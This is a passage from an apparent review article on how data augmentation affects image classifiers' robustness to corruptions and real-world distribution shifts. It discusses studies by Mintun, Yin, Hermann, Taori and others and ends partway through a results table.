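The effects are as large as in 2021, and the ranking again depends on the test. On TinyImageNet, AugMix beats Mixup with CutMix by 5.8 points on the old corruptions but loses by 4.2 on the new ones (C-bar). The mixing methods also gain more on the new corruptions than on the old (11.4 points versus 4.9 on CIFAR-100). Smaller gains on C-bar were therefore typical of the recipes that Mintun and colleagues tested, not of augmentation in general. Several of those recipes came from papers that aimed for good ImageNet-C scores.

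An augmentation's effect also depends on the dataset and on the other augmentations used with it. Random Erasing with noise gains 14.3 points on the old corruptions for CIFAR-100 but only 2.9 for TinyImageNet. Gains from different augmentations also can't simply be added together. Mixup and CutMix help when added to default augmentation, but adding them to the researchers' own method lowered its accuracy on the old corruptions by about 2.5 points on both datasets.

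Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs for each recipe, which makes small differences in the table hard to interpret. This selection is less likely to explain the large reversals.

In the same study, a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, was pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on TinyImageNet for 20 passes through the data. Adding TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and noise raised its accuracy by 3.1 points on the old corruptions and 1.6 on the new ones. The same recipe raised the accuracy of two convolutional networks without this pre-training by 12.8 and 16.7 points on the old corruptions. Augmentation during fine-tuning may matter less for a model that starts with good features, but these models differ in both architecture and training history. TinyImageNet's pictures also come from ImageNet, so the transformer's earlier training matched its new task unusually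 closely.

Papers from 2026 still treat augmentation as a main route to corruption robustness. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes it as a dominant direction that "consistently improves robustness", but *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) notes that training on specific corruptions fails to generalise to unseen ones and that fine-tuning large pre-trained models can help substantially. Both statements summarise earlier work rather than report new measurements. "Consistently" is too strong for individual augmentations, since some make a model less robust.

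### Which single augmentations help?

Recipes such as AugMix combine many operations, so their scores don't show which operation helped. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) tested 39 augmentations separately. They trained a ResNet-50 with each augmentation on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and a baseline without augmentation.

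They then tested all 40 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. Twelve sets, the "noise" group, contain pictures degraded digitally, for example with noise or blur. The other five, the "style" group, contain sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, pictures in painting styles, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The table shows six augmentations that the researchers picked as examples because they improved both ordinary accuracy and robustness. The first row gives the baseline's accuracy, and the other rows give the change from the baseline in points.

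| Augmentation | Ordinary pictures | Noise group | Style group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.06% | 42.99% | 28.92% |
| Grid distortion, then resizing | +5.86 | +5.68 | +0.41 |
| Grid distortion, repeating the edges | +4.69 | +4.48 | +1.19 |
| Zooming in on the centre | +1.95 | +4.17 | +2.74 |
| Horizontal shift | +3.12 | +3.81 | +4.27 |
| Rotation | +4.69 | +3.28 | +1.82 |
| Vertical shift | +3.51 | +1.45 | +3.72 |

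The best augmentation depends on the distribution shift. Grid distortion, which stretches some parts of a picture and squeezes others, gained most on the noise group and almost nothing on the style group. Moving the picture horizontally helped about equally on both. Over all 17 sets, darkening the pictures came first and brightening them came eighth. Elastic transform, which adds a wavy distortion, left the model 3.5 points less accurate than the baseline.

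Golpayegani and colleagues doubled the training set for each augmented model, while the baseline trained only on the original pictures. All the models made the same number of passes through their data, so part of each augmented model's gain may come from longer training. Comparisons among the augmentations are therefore fairer than comparisons with the baseline. The elastic transform model scored lower than the baseline even with the extra training.

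The accuracies on ordinary pictures also look less precise than their two decimals suggest. Allowing for rounding, all seven are multiples of 1/256, and the batch size was 256, which suggests that the researchers measured them on a single batch. If so, chance would typically move each figure by one or two points. The figures for altered pictures don't follow this pattern, but the paper gives only one value for each augmentation and doesn't estimate the variation between runs. The half-point gain from grid distortion on the style group could easily be due to chance.

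### The same augmentation at different strengths

The strength of an augmentation can matter as much as its type. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 on images with added Gaussian noise and varied the noise's standard deviation, $\sigma$. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so $\sigma = 0.5$ is heavy noise. They left half of the images in each batch clean to preserve accuracy on clean images.

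The best single value of $\sigma$ was about 0.5. The researchers also tried drawing $\sigma$ at random from 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, the five strengths of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The table gives accuracies on the full test and on the 12 corruption types that remain without the three kinds of noise.

| Training | All 15 types (%) | Without noise types (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2 | 42.3 |
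| Patch Gaussian | 43.6 | 43.7 |
| Gaussian noise, five test strengths | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 50.4 |

The two versions of full-image Gaussian noise, one at the test's own strengths and one at the heavier $\sigma = 0.5$, score equally well on the whole test. When the noise types are left out, the heavier version scores 1.9 points higher. Training at the test's own strengths gives 67% accuracy on Gaussian noise, against 58% for $\sigma = 0.5$, but lower accuracy on all four kinds of blur. Leaving out the noise types also moves AugMix from one point behind Gaussian noise to three points ahead.

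Rusak and colleagues marked the full-test scores of models trained with Gaussian noise because these break the rule against training on test corruptions. They also trained a model on speckle noise, which is outside the main 15 corruption types, and it scored 46.4%. But they compared values of $\sigma$ by their ImageNet-C scores, so the score for the best value is probably a little optimistic, even on non-noise corruptions.

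These results help explain why earlier papers disagreed about noise. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues found that the benefit of training on one distortion did not carry over to others, but Rusak and colleagues point out that those experiments used much heavier noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues found a modest benefit. They trained an Inception-v3 network from scratch, drawing $\sigma$ from between 0 and 0.4 and adding noise to every picture, and accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 38.8% to 42.7%. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of network with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.4 and half of the pictures clean, and accuracy rose from 41.6% to 49.5%, about twice the gain.

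A paper could describe either procedure as "Gaussian noise augmentation, maximum strength 0.4". The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of strengths, because only one team started from a trained network, and that also affects results. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained a ResNet-50 with noise from scratch than when they used fine-tuning.

### Uneven effects across classes

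Average accuracy can hide large losses on individual classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, pre-trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then applied it to iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Adding random cropping to the pre-training lowered accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%. This is an extreme example from a dataset with thousands of classes, so it doesn't show the typical effect on a class.

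Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, examined similar losses on ImageNet, where earlier work had found drops of up to 20 points for individual classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks on crops that kept a random share of each picture's area, and varied the minimum share. A lower minimum makes the augmentation stronger, and the lowest they tried was the default, 8%.

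A large part of the apparent harm came from the labels. ImageNet gives each picture one label, even if the picture shows several objects or fits two overlapping classes. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the models with newer annotations that accept any plausible label. The average loss for the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most shrank from about 5 points to 1. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11 points.

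For the class "barn spider", the measured effect of cropping depends on which labels are used. With the older labels, accuracy fell from 63% to 47% when the minimum crop went from 70% of the picture to 8%. With the newer ones, accuracy was highest at the strongest crop setting, because the model had shifted to predicting a different label that was also acceptable.

Some of the harm is real, as when a small crop from a picture of a car contains little except a wheel but keeps the label "car". Training on such crops can make the model classify wheels as cars, which lowers accuracy on the class "wheel". The remedy is to crop the car pictures less, since changing the wheel pictures would leave the misleading car crops in place. Balestriero and colleagues had earlier applied augmentation only to the classes that benefited from it, but the other classes still lost accuracy. When Kirichenko and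 colleagues instead adjusted the augmentation of the classes that the model predicted too often, accuracy on the affected group rose by 2.5 points.

The size of the remaining losses is uncertain. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so the 16-point fall for barn spiders is a difference of eight pictures. Chance variation also tends to make the losses look larger, because Kirichenko and colleagues measured each one from the class's best accuracy at any cropping strength. All these results are for ordinary photographs, so they don't show which classes gain or lose on corrupted ones.

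### Variation between training runs

Two networks trained with the same recipe get different scores because training starts from random values and takes the pictures in random order. In Mintun and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of the average error over five runs was 0.1 to 0.7 points on ImageNet-C and 0.2 to 0.4 points on ImageNet-C-bar. The recipes they trained themselves produced gains of 3 to 9 points on ImageNet-C, far more than this variation.

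The 0.1-point gap between AugMix and Patch Gaussian on ImageNet-C is too small to interpret, since AugMix's own score varies by 0.7 points between runs. AutoAugment's 0.9-point lead over Patch Gaussian on ImageNet-C-bar is about four times its standard error, so the reversal is probably real, but comparing only one network trained with each recipe could occasionally miss it. With the two corruptions removed, both recipes score within 0.2 points of the baseline, which is not a detectable gain. The downloaded models have only one run each, so their variation is unknown.

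Results for individual corruptions vary more between runs than averages do. Patch Gaussian's error on the blue noise sample corruption has a standard deviation of 2.9 points over the five ImageNet runs. On CIFAR-10, the baseline's error on the same corruption has a standard deviation of 5.1 points over ten runs. An apparent 5-point improvement on one corruption in a single run may therefore have little to do with the augmentation.

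Scores can differ more between laboratories than between runs. The two Inception-v3 baselines in the noise experiments, both without added noise, scored 38.8% and 41.6% on ImageNet-C. This 2.8-point gap is nearly as large as AutoAugment's gain in the ResNet-50 comparison. A team that trains its own model but copies the baseline's score from another paper could report a gain of this size even if its augmentation had no effect.

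## Why does an augmentation help with some shifts and not with others?

An augmentation tends to help with corruptions that resemble it. This is the best-tested explanation, and it predicts fairly well which augmentation recipes will do better on 12 of the 15 standard corruption types. Other explanations concern the scale of the detail that a corruption changes, the variety of the augmented images, the model's reliance on shape or texture, and the model's sensitivity to small changes in its parameters. These explain some results that similarity does not, but each also fails on some tests.

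### Similarity to the test corruption

Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, each with one type of image operation. Following AugMix, they overlaid several randomly altered copies of each picture. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none of them had trained on. The networks trained with geometric operations, such as sideways shifts, clearly beat the baseline, while those trained with colour operations showed no improvement. This is probably because overlaid, shifted copies resemble motion blur, whereas recoloured copies do not.

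A different experiment supports the same conclusion. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on all but one of the CIFAR-10 corruptions that they could run during training, then tested each network on the one left out. Accuracy on impulse noise, with other kinds of noise still in the training set, rose from 54% to 90%. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, and accuracy on brightness fell slightly. Fog and brightness left less room for improvement, but even in relative terms, the error fell by nearly 80% on impulse noise and only about 6% on fog.

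### Minimal sample distance

To test the idea on many recipes, Mintun and colleagues needed a number for how similar an augmentation is to a corruption. Comparing pixels would not work well, since two pictures of the same noise can differ at every pixel. They used a trained network's internal features instead, in three steps:

1. Take a network trained with default augmentation only, and read off the values in its last hidden layer. These values are the picture's features, $\hat{f}(x)$.
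2. Apply a transform $t$ (an augmentation or a corruption) to the picture, and subtract the original picture's features from those of the altered one.
3. Average the difference over a fixed set of 100 pictures.

The result is the transform feature, which describes what the transform does to pictures in general:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\big]$$

Corruptions and augmentations both have random settings, so each produces a cloud of points in this feature space. For the corruption, Mintun and colleagues averaged 100 random draws to get one central point. For the recipe, they drew a set $\mathbb{A}$ of 100,000 augmentations and kept only the one closest to that point. The remaining gap is the minimal sample distance (MSD):

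$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

A more obvious measure is the distance between the centres of the two clouds, $\|\mathbb{E}_a[f(a)] - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\|$. The invented example below shows how the two measures can give conflicting results. It has only two features, and the average corruption is at (4, 0).

| Recipe | Sampled augmentations | Centre of the samples | Distance between centres | MSD |
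|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | (0, 4), (−4, 0), (0, −4), (4, 1) | (0, 0.25) | 4.0 | 1 |
| Narrow | (1, 0), (1.5, 0), (2, 0), (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.125) | 2.5 | 2 |

The narrow recipe's centre is closer to the corruption, but none of its samples comes within 2 units of it. The broad recipe's samples point in all directions and mostly cancel out in the average, but one of them, (4, 1), is only 1 unit away. MSD therefore predicts that the broad recipe will help more. This prediction assumes that a network can learn from a few relevant examples even if most of its training pictures look nothing like the test pictures.

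Mintun and colleagues checked this assumption by training networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then testing them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between centres grew steadily. The test error and the MSD both stayed low until the share was almost zero.

They found much the same with AugMix. An ordinary training run draws about 5 million different AugMix alterations, but a random set of around 1,000, used repeatedly, gave the same accuracy on corrupted pictures. When the researchers chose the alterations closest to the test corruptions, about 100 were enough to beat ordinary AugMix by roughly one point. Choosing the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about five points. Including some alterations similar to the test corruptions therefore matters much more than how often they appear, so a recipe can include many unrelated operations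 with little loss of accuracy.

### How well does MSD predict errors?

The main test used nine basic operations, five geometric and four involving colour. Each subset of the nine is a recipe, giving $2^9 = 512$ recipes. Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each recipe, then compared the recipe's MSD to each CIFAR-10 corruption with the network's error on that corruption. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

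The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types, and was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). The other three types were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). The distance between centres typically correlated poorly with error. The pattern across corruptions was much the same when the features came from a different type of network.

Recipes with more operations cover more of the feature space, so the number of operations alone could produce some of this correlation. But the distances also depended on which operations a recipe included. Recipes with solarize were much closer to impulse noise, probably because both add bright pixels, but no closer to motion blur. Recipes with sideways shifts were closer to motion blur but not to impulse noise.

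Published augmentation recipes mostly followed the same trend. Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions, as expected, and also to frosted glass blur, which resembles noise because it shuffles neighbouring pixels.

Fog was an exception because AutoAugment's distance from fog did not predict its error there, even though the correlation across the 512 recipes was fairly strong at 0.68. For brightness, the researchers suggest that the problem is the features, because pictures already vary a lot in brightness and a single average change may describe the corruption poorly.

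Some of the benefit may come from changes to the averages that many image networks collect during training and use to rescale their internal signals. Mintun and colleagues took a network trained with default augmentation and replaced these averages with ones collected from augmented pictures, without changing the weights. MSD still correlated with the error, though less strongly than after full training.

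MSD is also limited in practice because computing it requires applying the test shift to ordinary pictures. This is easy for blur, but a photograph of a dog in Lyon has no matching original from Toronto to subtract.

### Coarse and fine detail

Yin and colleagues analyzed corruptions by frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change gradually across the picture, like a bright sky fading into a dark street, and high-frequency ones change from one pixel to the next, like fur or film grain. Most of the energy in natural pictures is at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so it is a high-frequency corruption compared with natural pictures. Fog and contrast changes mainly affect low frequencies.

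A network can classify images using either coarse or fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Networks given only coarse detail, which looked like blobs of colour, reached over 30% accuracy, and those given only fine detail, which was almost invisible to people, reached about 50%. Yin and colleagues proposed that training on noise teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse detail, which should make it do better on noise and worse on fog.

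The table shows accuracies on some of the CIFAR-10 corruptions. In the "low-pass filter" column, a filter removed fine detail from every picture before it reached the network. This forces the network to rely on coarse detail, as noise training supposedly does. The version of AutoAugment used here has no brightness or contrast operations.

| Test | Ordinary training (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Low-pass filter (%) | AutoAugment (%) |
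|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 60.0 | 85.6 |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 76.2 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 types | 77.3 | 82.9 | 83.0 | 86.1 |

Noise training raised accuracy by 25 points on shot noise and lowered it by 25 on contrast. The filter produced the same pattern of gains and losses on noise, fog and contrast, which supports the proposed mechanism. On ImageNet, noise training lowered accuracy on fog from 57% to 47%, while a filter that removed coarse detail raised it to 65%.

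The researchers also measured the share of each corruption's energy at high frequencies:

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

Here $X$ is the original picture, $C(X)$ is the corrupted one, and $H$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Overall, the higher this share, the more noise training helped. Motion blur does not fit this pattern well, because it removes fine detail but noise training slightly worsened performance on it.

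Yin and colleagues found a more serious exception when they tried to fix the problem with fog. They trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average energy as fog at every frequency. Under the frequency account, this should have helped. Instead, accuracy fell from 96% to 91% on the mildest fog and from 74% to 46% on the heaviest. Two corruptions can therefore match in frequency and still affect a network very differently. Yin and colleagues suggest that coarse detail is harder to ignore because it carries so much of the information in natural pictures.

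They recommend more varied augmentation to avoid the trade-off. AutoAugment improved on ordinary training for all 15 corruption types except pixelation. Its remaining colour operations may still resemble a change of contrast, so that similarity could explain part of the gain.

### Affinity and diversity

Variety may also matter in its own right. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, proposed two measures of an augmentation. Affinity is the change in accuracy when a model trained on clean pictures meets augmented ones:

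$$\text{Affinity} = \text{acc}(m, D'_{\text{val}}) - \text{acc}(m, D_{\text{val}})$$

Here $m$ is the model, $D_{\text{val}}$ is a set of clean validation pictures, and $D'_{\text{val}}$ is the same set after augmentation. If the model gets 90% of the clean pictures right and 75% of the augmented ones, the affinity is −15 percentage points. A simple robustness score is calculated the same way, but affinity describes the augmentation instead of the model.

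Diversity is the final training loss of a model trained with the augmentation. An augmentation that keeps producing new and difficult versions of each image is harder to fit, so the training loss stays higher.

The researchers tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. Neither affinity nor diversity predicted accuracy alone, but the two together did much better. Accuracy rose with affinity among augmentations of equal diversity, and it generally rose with diversity among those of equal affinity. Some successful augmentations changed the pictures drastically. Cutout with a square 16 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 picture, had an affinity below −15 points and still raised test accuracy by more than 2 points.

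Augmentation had to keep producing new versions of each picture to help. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues altered every training picture once and reused the altered set throughout training, almost all augmentations did worse than no augmentation, and the few that did better gained less than the margin of error.

All these accuracies were measured on ordinary test pictures, so they do not show what helps under a shift. The theory of Bouyahia and colleagues also covers only ordinary test data. In that theory, larger changes to the inputs have the drawback of moving further from the original distribution, but they also make the trained model depend less on individual training examples, which is a benefit.

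Under a shift, low affinity seems to cost less. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, expressed the value of an augmentation as a number of extra real pictures. They fitted one curve to the accuracy of models trained without augmentation, $f_{\text{ref}}$, and one to models trained with it, $f_{\text{aug}}$, as the number of training pictures $x$ grew. The extra pictures that the augmentation is worth are then

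$$v(x) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big) - x$$

With 50,000 real images, TrivialAugment improved results on an ordinary test as much as adding about 100,000 more real images. This benefit shrank quickly as the real dataset grew. Mirroring helped less at its peak but kept helping up to about 350,000 images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the stronger augmentations helped more than any number of extra unaltered images. Replacing each image with a single altered version hurt results on the ordinary test, but on the corrupted images it helped more than adding almost any amount of unaltered data.

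This makes sense because more clean photographs do not teach a model much about noise or blur. But the result does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of similarity to the test, because TrivialAugment's operations include changes of contrast and brightness, which are also in the corruption test. Researchers also disagree about affinity. Geiping and colleagues cite work by Marcu and Prugel-Bennett, who found that an augmentation's value cannot be measured by how much it deforms the data.

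### Shape and texture

Another explanation is that augmentation changes which features of an object a model relies on. Researchers test this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

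Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a standard ResNet-50 gave the shape answer for 11.7% of these pictures and the texture answer for 48.4%. Its shape bias, which is the percentage of those shape and texture answers that were shape answers, was 19.5%, compared with an average of about 96% for people.

Random cropping was part of the cause. With centre crops instead, the ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 28.4%. A small random crop may show a dog's fur but cut off most of its outline, which makes texture the more reliable clue. Colour distortion, blur and noise also raised shape bias, probably because they disturb texture more than outlines. Hermann and colleagues then combined these changes, adding one at a time. The last three columns give accuracies.

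| Training, with each change added to those above | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet (%) | Sketches (%) | Stylised pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 | 9.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 | 11.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 | 12.6 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 | 14.5 |
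| Augmentation applied more often | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 | 15.1 |
| Training three times as long | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 | 14.9 |

Shape bias and accuracy on sketches and stylised pictures all rose, which fits the explanation, but they did not rise together. Colour distortion provided 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches but raised shape bias by only 6.3 points. The last three changes raised shape bias by another 26 points but sketch accuracy by less than one. Sketches have little colour, so learning to depend less on colour, rather than more on shape, could explain most of the gain on them.

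A larger comparison by Gavrikov and Keuper found no general link between shape bias and robustness. Earlier studies had often compared different architectures, which affect both bias and robustness, so they used 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in training. They tested four kinds of generalisation: ordinary images, robustness tests (mainly corruptions), changes of concept such as sketches and cartoons, and adversarial attacks.

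Models with a stronger shape bias were less accurate on ordinary pictures. Among models trained without adversarial examples, shape bias correlated only with performance on changed concepts, and only moderately. Adversarially trained models did best on changed concepts and adversarial attacks when their shape bias was about 0.5, and were less accurate when it was higher or lower.

Gavrikov and Keuper also tested for frequency bias, measured by how well a model classifies pictures that contain only low or only high frequencies. Across all the models, reliance on low frequencies correlated meaningfully with adversarial robustness, but not with most other kinds of generalisation. Some ability to use high frequencies correlated with better results on everything except adversarial attacks, but even the best model recognised only 9% of the high-frequency pictures on average.

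The other was the critical band, the range of frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition. Its width correlated with several results, though often with many outliers, and its centre correlated with none. Gavrikov and Keuper concluded that no single bias they tested could explain generalisation as a whole.

This is consistent with Yin and colleagues' findings about noise and fog, because Gavrikov and Keuper averaged over many corruptions. A low-frequency bias that helps with noise and hurts with fog could leave their average score unchanged. Their study is evidence against using any of these biases as a general measure of robustness, but one of them may still matter for a particular shift.

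### Flat minima

The remaining explanation concerns how the loss changes around the low point where training ends. This minimum is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Many researchers associate flat minima with better generalisation, and Geiping and colleagues report that augmentation tends to lead to them.

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, tried to connect augmentation, flatness and robustness mathematically. Their theory covers augmentations that keep the label, so it excludes Mixup. Its central assumption is that the augmentation can produce every possible small change to a picture, up to some distance $\gamma_{\mathcal{A}}$:

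$$P_{\mathcal{A}}(x+\delta \mid x) > 0 \quad \text{for all } \|\delta\| \le \gamma_{\mathcal{A}}$$

Yoo and Yoon then use the fact that a small change to the input can have the same effect as a small change to the parameters. For example, the one-parameter model $f(x) = \theta x$ outputs 6 when $\theta = 2$ and $x = 3$. Raising $x$ to 3.3 gives 6.6, and so does raising $\theta$ to 2.2. They derive a general version of this for neural networks, which implies that a model with low loss on all pictures near its training pictures also has low loss for all parameter values near its own. They conclude that, among models with zero loss, the sharpest one trained on augmented data is at least as flat as the sharpest one trained on the original data.

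Their main result is an upper limit on the error under a shift. With probability at least $1-p$,

$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{T}} < \hat{\mathcal{E}}_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Div}(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{T}) + \max_{k}\sqrt{\frac{v_k\log(N/v_k)}{N} + \frac{\log(M/p)}{N}}$$

The terms on the right are the error on augmented training data, the difference between the original distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and the test distribution $\mathcal{T}$, and a penalty for model complexity. In the penalty, $N$ is the number of augmented examples, $M$ is the number of small regions needed to cover the parameter space, and $v_k$ measures the complexity of the models in region $k$. A larger $\gamma_{\mathcal{A}}$ allows larger regions, so $M$ falls and the limit tightens.

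The limit does little to explain why an augmentation helps with one shift and not another. Only the middle term depends on the test distribution, and it compares that distribution with the original data, so the augmentation does not affect it. Training on blur would lower the limit by the same amount for blurred pictures and for sketches. Lowering the limit also does not guarantee a lower error.

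The assumption is also strict. Gaussian noise satisfies it because it can change every pixel independently, but AugMix, strictly speaking, does not, because its output is determined by a few random settings that cannot produce every small change to the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR picture. In their experiments, Yoo and Yoon measured only how many altered pictures lie close to the original, which is a weaker condition.

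The table shows some of their results. PixMix blends other pictures into the original, and StyleAug repaints it in random styles. PACS is a domain generalisation test with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-100: altered pictures within distance 0.5 (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | PACS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.1 | 69.4 | 79.8 |
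| AugMix | 9.9 | 42.6 | 69.3 | 82.1 |
| RandAugment | 3.8 | 46.6 | 66.9 | 83.4 |
| PixMix | 0.1 | 35.1 | 61.5 | 79.5 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01 | 62.3 | 56.7 | 64.4 |
| StyleAug | 0 | 70.9 | 75.5 | 83.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the three methods that produce some nearby pictures reduced the error on corruptions, and the two that produce almost none increased it. The first three also led to flatter minima on all three measures used. Yoo and Yoon see this as support for the theory.

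The detailed results fit this explanation less well. PixMix produces far fewer nearby pictures than AugMix but has a lower error. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment produce almost equal shares of nearby pictures, but AugMix left the error unchanged while DeepAugment cut it by nearly 13 points. StyleAug produces no nearby pictures in the CIFAR test and hardly any on ImageNet, yet it had the highest accuracy on PACS. One simple explanation for the PACS result is similarity, since repainting a photograph makes it look more like a painting.

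The comparison also covers only five augmentations, which differ in many other ways. Varying the share of nearby pictures within one recipe would test the theory better.

### What does each explanation predict for a new shift?

Suppose a company expects grease to build up on the camera lenses of its delivery robots and wants to know which augmentation recipe will help. Grease softens fine detail and lowers contrast.

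To choose a recipe by similarity, the company would write a program that imitates grease, apply it to ordinary pictures, and compute each recipe's MSD. A recipe that overlays shifted copies and changes contrast would probably come closest. But the company could train on the program's output instead, so MSD is more useful for explaining a robustness score than for choosing a recipe.

If the frequency account is right, noise training should help with the lost detail and hurt with the lost contrast, so the overall result depends on which loss is larger. A few pairs of pictures of the same scene, taken with clean and greasy lenses, would be enough to measure both losses. The failure with fog noise is a reason to also test the recipe on those pictures, even if its frequencies seem to match.

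A shape-biased model might cope better with a greasy lens, because grease blurs textures such as fur and brickwork before it hides an object's outline. The evidence for this is weak, since Gavrikov and Keuper found no general link between shape bias and performance on corrupted images.

Diversity, affinity and flatness describe the recipe and the trained model, so they would rank the candidate recipes in the same order for grease, fog and sketches. No fixed ranking can be right for every shift, because the order of recipes changes even between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar.

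## Do the gains carry over to shifts found in real data?

Some gains carry over. Augmentation recipes that raise scores on corrupted images have also improved results on drawings, toys and naturally blurry photographs. The same recipes have done little for photographs from a new country, or for a new test set collected in the same way as the old one. The largest gain on real data described below, about 15 points on tissue slides from new hospitals, came from an augmentation designed for that shift.

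### Two studies that reached different conclusions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to find out whether robustness to synthetic shifts predicts robustness to natural ones. The synthetic tests, such as ImageNet-C, alter existing images. The seven natural tests use unaltered images and include ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and sets of video frames. They calculated each model's effective robustness (its accuracy under a shift beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts) on both kinds of test, then checked whether the two were correlated among models outside the standard group.

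The correlation was weak. Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and one of 0.06 with effective robustness on ObjectNet. Their results for individual ResNet-50 models show how little a large gain on corrupted pictures can mean for new photographs:

| Training | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted pictures (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
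|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13 | 41.59 | −0.77 |
| CutMix | 78.60 | 44.70 | −1.10 |
| Stylized-ImageNet with ImageNet | 74.59 | 47.91 | +0.55 |
| Mixup | 77.47 | 48.20 | −0.54 |
| AugMix | 77.54 | 50.78 | −0.53 |
| DeepAugment | 76.66 | 53.91 | +0.73 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.82 | 58.29 | −0.08 |

DeepAugment with AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by 16.7 points but raised effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by only 0.7 points. Two other ordinarily trained ResNet-50 models in the collection scored −0.56 and −0.36 on ImageNetV2, so a difference of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence of a real gain.

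Robustness to some individual corruptions predicted natural robustness better than average robustness across corruptions did, but training on those corruptions did not make models more robust to natural shifts. One model trained with random changes of colour saturation lost 1 point of accuracy on test pictures with artificially changed saturation, while a baseline model lost 12. On neighbouring video frames, the first model lost 18 points and the baseline lost 19.

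The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets. Models trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points on ImageNetV2. But this did not always work, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures from a Google dataset scored −0.23.

Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in the paper that introduced ImageNet-R and DeepAugment. They tested larger models, extra training data, architectural changes and augmentation on several natural shifts. The table shows some of their augmentation results. The first four columns of figures are error rates, so lower is better. The clothing column gives mean average precision, a score for pictures with several labels, where higher is better.

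| Training of the ResNet-50 | Ordinary photos, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Shop fronts, North America | Shop fronts, France | Clothing, shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 | 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
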